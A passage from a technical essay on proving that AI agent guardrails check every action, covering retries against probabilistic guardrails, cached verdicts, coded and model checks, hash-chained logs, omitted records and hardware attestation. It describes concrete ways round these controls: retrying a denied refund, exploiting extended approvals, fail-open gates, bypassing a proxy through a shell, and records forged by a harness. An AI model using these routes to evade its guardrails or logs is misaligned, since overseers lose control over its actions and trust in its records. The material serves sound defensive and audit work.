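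An agent that retries gets a new verdict each time. Let *p* be the probability that the guardrail denies a particular forbidden refund, and assume that runs are independent:

chance that two runs disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*)
chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through = 1 − *p*ᵏ

If *p* is 0.95, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, and ten attempts give the refund a 40% chance of going out.

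*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends reporting, as separate numbers, the share of items on which a judge ever changes its verdict and how often the verdict changes on those items. The judges in that study differed greatly on the first number, but the second was between about 34% and 40% for all of them. A guardrail with a low average rate of verdict changes may therefore be close to guessing on a few borderline requests.

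### Verdicts that cover later requests

If the shop stored the first denial and returned it for every repeat, retrying would no longer help. Storing verdicts also saves a great deal of time, which is why AgentBouncer does it. For each system call or network request, it goes through these steps:

1. If the arbiter has already judged the same request during this task, reuse that verdict.
2. If a prepared list of 60 permissions covers the request, allow it.
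3. If the arbiter has extended an earlier approval to a folder or web address that contains the target, allow it.
4. Otherwise, ask the arbiter and store its verdict.

For example, when a software test writes a temporary file, the arbiter can approve that write and all later writes to the temporary folder, because more files will probably follow.

Tasks averaged 28,167 decisions each. Of these, 96.69% came from the prepared list, 3.28% from stored verdicts, and 0.03%, or 7.8 decisions, from the arbiter. Joos and Pradel estimate that asking the arbiter every time would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the list and stored verdicts, the arbiter takes 25 seconds and costs less than half a cent per task.

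Every intercepted call still waits for a verdict, so coverage and ordering can hold. But a model evaluates only about one call in 3,600. For the rest, the claim that every action is checked depends on the list being right and on earlier verdicts still applying.

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about stored results applies to AgentBouncer. It matches a file request by the operation, the file and whether the access is a read or a write, but it doesn't compare the file's content. If the arbiter allows a script to run and something then rewrites the script, AgentBouncer allows the new version too. Joos and Pradel point out that the new script would still need verdicts for any new actions it takes.

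Extended approvals are riskier because they cover files the arbiter has never considered. In one test, the arbiter let a harmless search read a list of processors and extended the approval to the whole system folder containing it. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting from that folder without a new judgment. This attack did little harm, as the setting contains only a memory size, and the arbiter allowed the same read in other tests. Of 340 attempted attacks, 36 succeeded, and stored verdicts accounted for this one and one other.

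Reusing verdicts also changes how a tester should run paired requests. Suppose the shop's guardrail stores verdicts by order number but not by amount. If the tester sends the 90-dollar and 900-dollar requests in separate sessions, the guardrail judges each one afresh and may pass the test. In the same session, it reuses the first request's verdict for the second. The tester should send both requests in one session, in both orders.

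Auditors need to know where each verdict came from. AgentTrust's language model judges an action only if the written rules give an ambiguous result. Even then, AgentTrust may reuse a stored verdict or re-evaluate only the parts of the conversation that have changed. If the log contains only "ALLOW", an auditor can't tell whether it came from a rule, a stored verdict or a new judgment.

### Coded checks and a decision model

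*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that uses code to check some parts of a policy and a model to check others. Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into both kinds of check. The code computes facts from tool records, such as whether a booking is less than 24 hours old. A decision model called Kev answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. Kev returns a probability for each answer instead of text, and JevAct treats the answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If the code finds a violation or Kev's answers don't satisfy the rule, JevAct sends the tool call back to the agent with an explanation.

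The researchers tested the parts separately on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Code and Kev | 72.0% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Kev only | 57.1% |
| Placebo: send every write back once | 50.0% |

Each configuration ran only once, and the difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks. The placebo tests whether a second chance alone helps the agent. GPT-4.1 did not benefit from it, but in another experiment gpt-oss-120b gained as much from the placebo as from the full gate. A higher task score is therefore weak evidence that a gate's verdicts are right.

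A more direct test used 260 labeled calls, 101 of them incorrect. The largest version of Kev flagged 32 of the incorrect calls and 2 of the correct ones. The smallest version flagged none. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86% of the airline tasks with the smallest version and 84% with the largest, perhaps because the coded checks were the same in both. Someone who looked only at task scores could conclude the smallest version was working well.

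Input length explains some of the misses. Among the 32 incorrect calls with inputs longer than 8,192 tokens, the largest version caught 11 and the middle-sized one caught 2. The questions encode the airline's policy and not what the customer asked for, so a booking for the wrong flight can still follow every fare rule. For this reason, 42 of the 101 incorrect calls didn't violate any of the rules the questions check.

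JevAct also doesn't check every write. After it sends a call back twice, the agent's next proposal runs unchecked, so a forbidden refund could go out on the third attempt. An error in the coded check counts as no violation, so this part fails open. The shop could change both choices in the harness, though an agent that can't find a permitted action might then get stuck.

### What a model can add, and what it can't guarantee

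Some decisions depend on meaning, which is hard to capture in rules written in advance. Joos and Pradel give the example of an agent that edits the shell's startup file, which is necessary if the user asked to change the command search path but suspicious if the task was to update a project's documentation. When they removed the arbiter and denied everything outside the list of 60 permissions, all 340 attacks failed, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its ordinary tasks. With the arbiter, it completed 72.9%, about the same as with no guardrail, and 10.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 99.4% with no guardrail. Few companies would accept an agent that fails most of its ordinary tasks, so for open-ended work, the realistic alternative to a learned guardrail may be a much looser set of rules.

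Learned guardrails can also be accurate, but their accuracy can vary widely between benchmarks. In the *ToolRosetta* tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked 98% of unsafe AgentDojo steps and only 1% of harmless ones. On AgentHarm, the same model with the same instructions blocked 83% of unsafe steps and 17% of harmless ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a similar drop for Llama-Guard-3-8B, which flagged 85% of violations in a curated set but 54% of the attacks from AgentDojo. It wrongly blocked about one harmless case in ten on both. A company can't assume that a detection rate measured on one kind of violation applies to the kinds it faces.

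A guarantee has to cover untested requests, including those an attacker chooses. Attackers may also write some of the text the guardrail reads. Attacks on AgentBouncer that placed text in the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks. Most of the successes involved actions that weren't clearly harmful. Joos and Pradel state that AgentBouncer provides no formal security guarantee and recommend combining it with restricted permissions and other controls.

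The shop can use a model without resting its guarantee on it by requiring both checks to agree:

allow = code allows ∧ model allows

*AgentTrust* similarly takes the more severe verdict when its rules and its model disagree. A mistake by the model can then block a legitimate refund or miss a problem that no rule covers, but it can't let through a 900-dollar refund that no manager approved. This guarantee covers only the coded rules, and for anything else the shop has only an error rate from its own tests.

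## Signed records and hardware attestation

A customer who wants to know whether a guardrail checked a refund can't run the shop's tests or install a sensor on its servers. An auditor who arrives six months later may have only the files the shop hands over. Both can use signed logs, which show whether somebody changed the records afterwards, and hardware attestation, which identifies the program that was running.

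### What a log entry needs

Commercial tracing tools record an agent's prompts and tool calls, but for debugging and monitoring, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out. Showing that a check governed an action takes more detail. Here is an invented entry for order 1004, for which the guardrail approved 80 dollars and the shop paid 800:

```
entry              3
approved action    hash of issue_refund(1004, 80)
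policy             refund rules, version 7
check started      09:15:44.00
check finished     09:15:44.20
verdict            ALLOW
payment started    09:15:44.31
executed action    hash of issue_refund(1004, 800)
```

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. The two hashes in this entry differ, so binding failed. The comparison works only if the harness computes the second hash from the request it actually sends. If it hashed the approved copy twice, the entry would show a match even though 800 dollars went out. Having the payment service compute the second hash would be safer.

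Both programs also have to write the refund in the same format before hashing it, since swapping two fields would change the hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization service that runs outside the agent's machine, uses a fixed encoding for its entries. Hashes can also keep personal data out of a log while letting the operator disclose it later, and *Mandato* (2026) uses them this way for sensitive arguments. But anyone who knows the order number could work out the refund amount from a plain hash by hashing each of the 100,000 possible amounts up to 1,000 dollars and comparing the results. Adding a secret random value to the refund data before hashing prevents this.

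An auditor needs the policy version to know which rules applied. If the rules are code, an outsider can rerun them on the recorded inputs and confirm the verdict, as *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes. A language model used as a guardrail might return a different verdict when rerun on the same inputs.

The recorded times show which event came first only if the clocks agree. In this entry, the check finished 110 milliseconds before the payment started. If the payment service's clock was 200 milliseconds fast, the payment actually started before the check finished. The shop could avoid relying on clocks by having the guardrail sign each verdict and putting the signature in the payment request, because a request that contains the signature can't be older than the verdict. If the payment service also refuses requests without a valid signature, and only the guardrail has the signing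 key, then the payment also depends on the verdict.

### Chaining the entries

Suppose an employee notices the 800-dollar payment and changes the approved amount in the log to match. A hash chain reveals this kind of edit because each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. With *r*ᵢ for entry *i*, *h*ᵢ for its hash and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the approved amount and keeps the last three digits.

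```
order   amount   calculation       hash    hash after 80 becomes 800
1001     240     7 ×   0 + 240     240     240
1003     150     7 × 240 + 150     830     830
1004      80     7 × 830 +  80     890     610
1005     130     7 × 890 + 130     360     400
```

The edit changes the hash of the edited entry and of every later entry. The toy hash is easy to defeat, because an amount of 1,080 gives the same three digits as 80. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash.

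The employee could still recalculate all the later hashes, unless doing so requires a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a keyed chain detected all 500 attempts by simulated attackers without the key to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. Taneja and Weber's gate also signs its receipts with a key that the operator holds. Such a key protects the shop from an employee who lacks it, but the shop could still use the key to forge records that a customer relies on.

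The remedy is for an outsider to keep a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor wrote down 360 on the evening of the refunds, the shop can't later present a chain that ends in 400. *aiAuthZ* lets operators store this hash in a public log or in storage that nobody can overwrite, and acknowledges that without it, a privileged user could rewrite the whole table undetected. Even with it, such a user can still rewrite anything added since the last stored hash.

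Shortening the log is even easier than rewriting it. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for assistants that view a user's screen, states that its chain still verifies if somebody cuts off the end or supplies an empty list. The table shows which evidence would reveal each change to the shop's log:

| What somebody does | Chain alone | Latest hash held by an outsider | Payment service's records |
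|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an old entry | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveal a changed payment |
| Edits an entry and recalculates the rest | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveal a changed payment |
| Cuts off the latest entries | Misses it | Reveals it, if the hash covers them | Reveal payments without entries |
| Writes a false entry to begin with | Misses it | Misses it | Reveal a false amount, not a false verdict |
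| Never writes the entry | Misses it | Misses it | Reveal the payment |

Chaining takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so 10,000 refunds would take about half a second and 5 megabytes.

### Actions that never reach the log

The last two rows of the table are the most serious for a guardrail, because in those cases the log is wrong from the start. *Hearsay* tested such cases on the coding agent aider. The researchers added a hash chain to the harness's record, then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

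Gaps also occur unintentionally. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs lacked tool calls the model had made. The harness never executed those calls, so no harm followed, but the records looked complete.

Zhao proves that a second, independent record is needed even when the guardrail's log is signed. Suppose the shop's agent issued two refunds in March, both with verdicts. If it had also issued a third refund that never reached the guardrail, the log would be identical, including its signatures. The log alone therefore can't show whether every refund had a verdict. It is easier to disprove that every refund had a verdict, since one unchecked refund in the second record is enough.

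Some papers use "complete" in a narrower sense. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime issues one signed receipt per tool call, and completeness means a verifier can find receipts the model failed to mention. *Mandato* claims an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Both guarantees cover only actions that pass through the program that writes the log.

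The outside record also has to identify who acted. In Zhao's worked example, a mail server recorded four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contained three. Other people could use the same account, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had sent the fourth. The shop would have the same problem whenever someone refunds an order by hand, unless the agent has its own login at the payment service.

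The log of Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) depends on a similar fact about the deployment. ARM runs as a separate process between the agent and its tool servers. For every call it allows or denies, it records the tool's name, the arguments, the decision, the reason, the result from each of its four policy layers, and the hash of the previous entry. An auditor could use this log to check which arguments ARM approved, but Chinaei's list of fields doesn't include a policy version or times.

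Chinaei claims that ARM achieves complete mediation because it is the only proxy between the agent and the tools, but concedes that this is "an operational assumption" that code alone can't guarantee, since whoever deploys ARM has to route every call through it. The prototype's 45 unit tests cover the policy engine and its tracking of data, but not attempts to bypass the proxy. If an agent bypassed the proxy by making a payment through a shell, ARM's log would not record it, and the log's chain would still verify.

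Few agent systems have even a chained log. Wang and colleagues grade traces as merely logged, tamper-evident or attested, and no system description in their survey establishes either of the two higher grades. They selected their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that do better. They also found no agreed measure of whether a trace is complete. They suggest running a system inside a reference harness that records everything, then comparing the system's trace with the harness's.

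*Hearsay* found much the same in the code of 16 agent frameworks. Thirteen keep no protected record, and the other three keep a log that the framework writes itself. Alterations are hard to detect reliably by reading the records. A model that read records one at a time identified 49% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. On a different set of runs, comparing records with an outside ledger found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

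### Proving which program ran

A log can't show which program wrote it. A developer could advertise a well-known guardrail, remove it and write "ALLOW" after every request. Publishing the agent's code would help, but many developers want to keep their prompts secret, and the published code might not be the code on the server. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove, without revealing the agent, that a public guardrail ran.

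It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Phones use such areas to protect fingerprint data and encryption keys, and cloud companies rent them out. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which program it loaded, so someone far away can check the program without access to the machine. Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, the version offered by Amazon's cloud service AWS. Their system works like this:

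1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program called the wrapper, which controls everything that goes into and out of the agent.
2. The wrapper starts in an isolated area, the enclave, and the hardware computes a hash *m* of its code, called the measurement.
3. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its prompts can stay secret.
4. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response *r*.
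5. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the hardware signs *m* and *d* together.
6. The user checks the signature with AWS's published key, compares *m* with a measurement computed from the public source code, and compares *d* with a hash of the message sent and the response received.

If all three checks succeed, the wrapper handled this message and produced this response. The user can then confirm from the wrapper's code, without needing timestamps, that no response leaves before the guardrail has finished.

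The researchers tested the checks by changing the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should. These tests confirm that the implementation compares the right values. In these tests, the researchers did not attack the enclave or look for a way around the guardrail inside the wrapper. Users also have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect its signing key.

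Running in the enclave added 25% to 38% to the time of each step:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks content safety | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent responds to the same messages | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki checks facts by searching the web | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent responds to the same questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

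Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5. With Llama Guard, a user would wait about one second longer in total. The times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough.

The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the 1.04 cents for a small ordinary server that can run the same agent. It cost more mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory. The monthly bill rises from about $8 to $140, which a shop that handles many refunds could easily afford.

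### What a valid proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues stress that proof that a guardrail ran isn't proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. The other 46% of unsafe content would pass, and each resulting response could still come with a valid proof. The guardrail also has to be open source so that users can compute its measurement, but this lets a dishonest developer study it and build an agent that gets past it. Their example is a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a genuine proof.

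Llama Guard also wasn't in the enclave. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models on other companies' computers. The measurement therefore covers the code that sends the request and handles the reply, but not the model that produces the verdict. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust that service. If the provider replaced the model with a weaker one under the same name, *m* would not change. A short coded rule about refunds would avoid this problem because the whole rule could be part of the measured program.

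It is harder to judge whether the guardrail checked earlier actions, because the signed hash covers the user's message and the final response but not the tool calls in between. Suppose the agent refunds 240 dollars and then replies "Your refund is on its way." The signature shows that the guardrail ran before the reply, but doesn't directly show that it checked the refund. The user can infer that only if the wrapper's code sends every tool call through the guardrail.

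In the researchers' implementation, the wrapper intercepts tool calls by running a local proxy, which is the agent's only connection to a language model. The proxy applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. That covers the calls a model requests, but a call to run a script may contain only the script's name, not its code. An agent that can execute commands inside the enclave might also interfere with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, not executable code, although the wrapper's own tools would still have to be safe.

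In the version deployed as a chatbot, the signed hash covers only the response, not the user's message. A reply such as "Yes, you qualify" could therefore carry a valid proof even if it answered a different question. The agent also decides when to offer an attestation, unless a user requests one. Proofs for some responses don't show that the others went through the same wrapper.

The shop could close several of these gaps by putting the refund rule in the wrapper, including the exact refund in the signed hash, and having the payment service accept only requests with a valid attestation. A program outside the enclave could then no longer issue refunds. The payment service would have to cooperate, and the wrapper would still need a reliable way to check whether a manager had approved the refund.

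### What laws and standards require

No law or standard now in force appears to require evidence that a check finished before an action began. The nearest requirement in the European Union is Article 12 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As Zhao quotes it, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Under a July 2026 amendment, Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products that contain AI. An agent that issues refunds may well fall outside both groups.

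Drafts of technical standards go further in some respects. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a draft on agent identity in September 2026. According to Zhao, the draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, including the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient of an email. The shop could meet that minimum by recording "issue_refund" without the amount, but an auditor then couldn't check binding. In its security guidance, the nonprofit OWASP does ask developers to log such arguments.

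The same IETF draft has stricter rules for approvals. A click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization unless it is tied to a permission from a separate authorization server. This is useful for refunds that need a manager's approval, because the harness can't create that approval by itself. But the permission shows that somebody authorized the refund, not that a guardrail examined it.

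Another IETF proposal calls for evidence that an auditor can verify without the operator's cooperation and that lets the auditor detect omissions. This evidence covers what an agent did, so even a complete record could leave open whether a check came before the action. Both proposals are drafts and create no legal duty.

The US standards institute NIST has published draft templates for documenting AI, but they cover only datasets and models and have no field for an approval gate. Zhao has proposed that NIST ask what decides whether a model's proposed action takes effect, which is close to asking whether a guardrail checks every action before it runs. Two standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting approval in September 2026. Zhao could not obtain either text, and they may cover approval gates when they are published.

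Auditors don't have to wait for a new law to ask for better evidence. International rules for assurance engagements already tell them to establish, before they accept a job, that suitable criteria exist and that they can obtain the evidence. Zhao applies this to agents by requiring four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "A guardrail checks every refund" has none of these. The shop could instead claim:

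- **Policy:** under version 7 of the refund rules, every refund needs an allow verdict for the same order and amount before payment.
- **Scope:** all refunds from the agent's own payment account in March.
- **Records:** the guardrail's log, with its latest hash stored by the auditor each day, and the payment service's log.
- **Decision:** the auditor matches every payment to a verdict and compares the details and times.

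Order 1002 would contradict the claim under these terms because it has a payment but no verdict. If the shop had lost that hour of the guardrail's log, the auditor would have to call the result undecidable and report the lost log separately. Order 1005 would pass, even though the harness ignores verdicts.

The auditor could catch that fault by watching a test in which the guardrail denies a refund that would otherwise go out. If the tested wrapper ran in an enclave, the auditor could also record its measurement and compare it with the measurements in attestations made after the visit. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier system, attestable audits, that similarly lets users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed a security audit. A matching measurement shows that the shop still runs the wrapper the auditor tested, but settings outside the wrapper, such as which other programs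 can use the payment account, could have changed.
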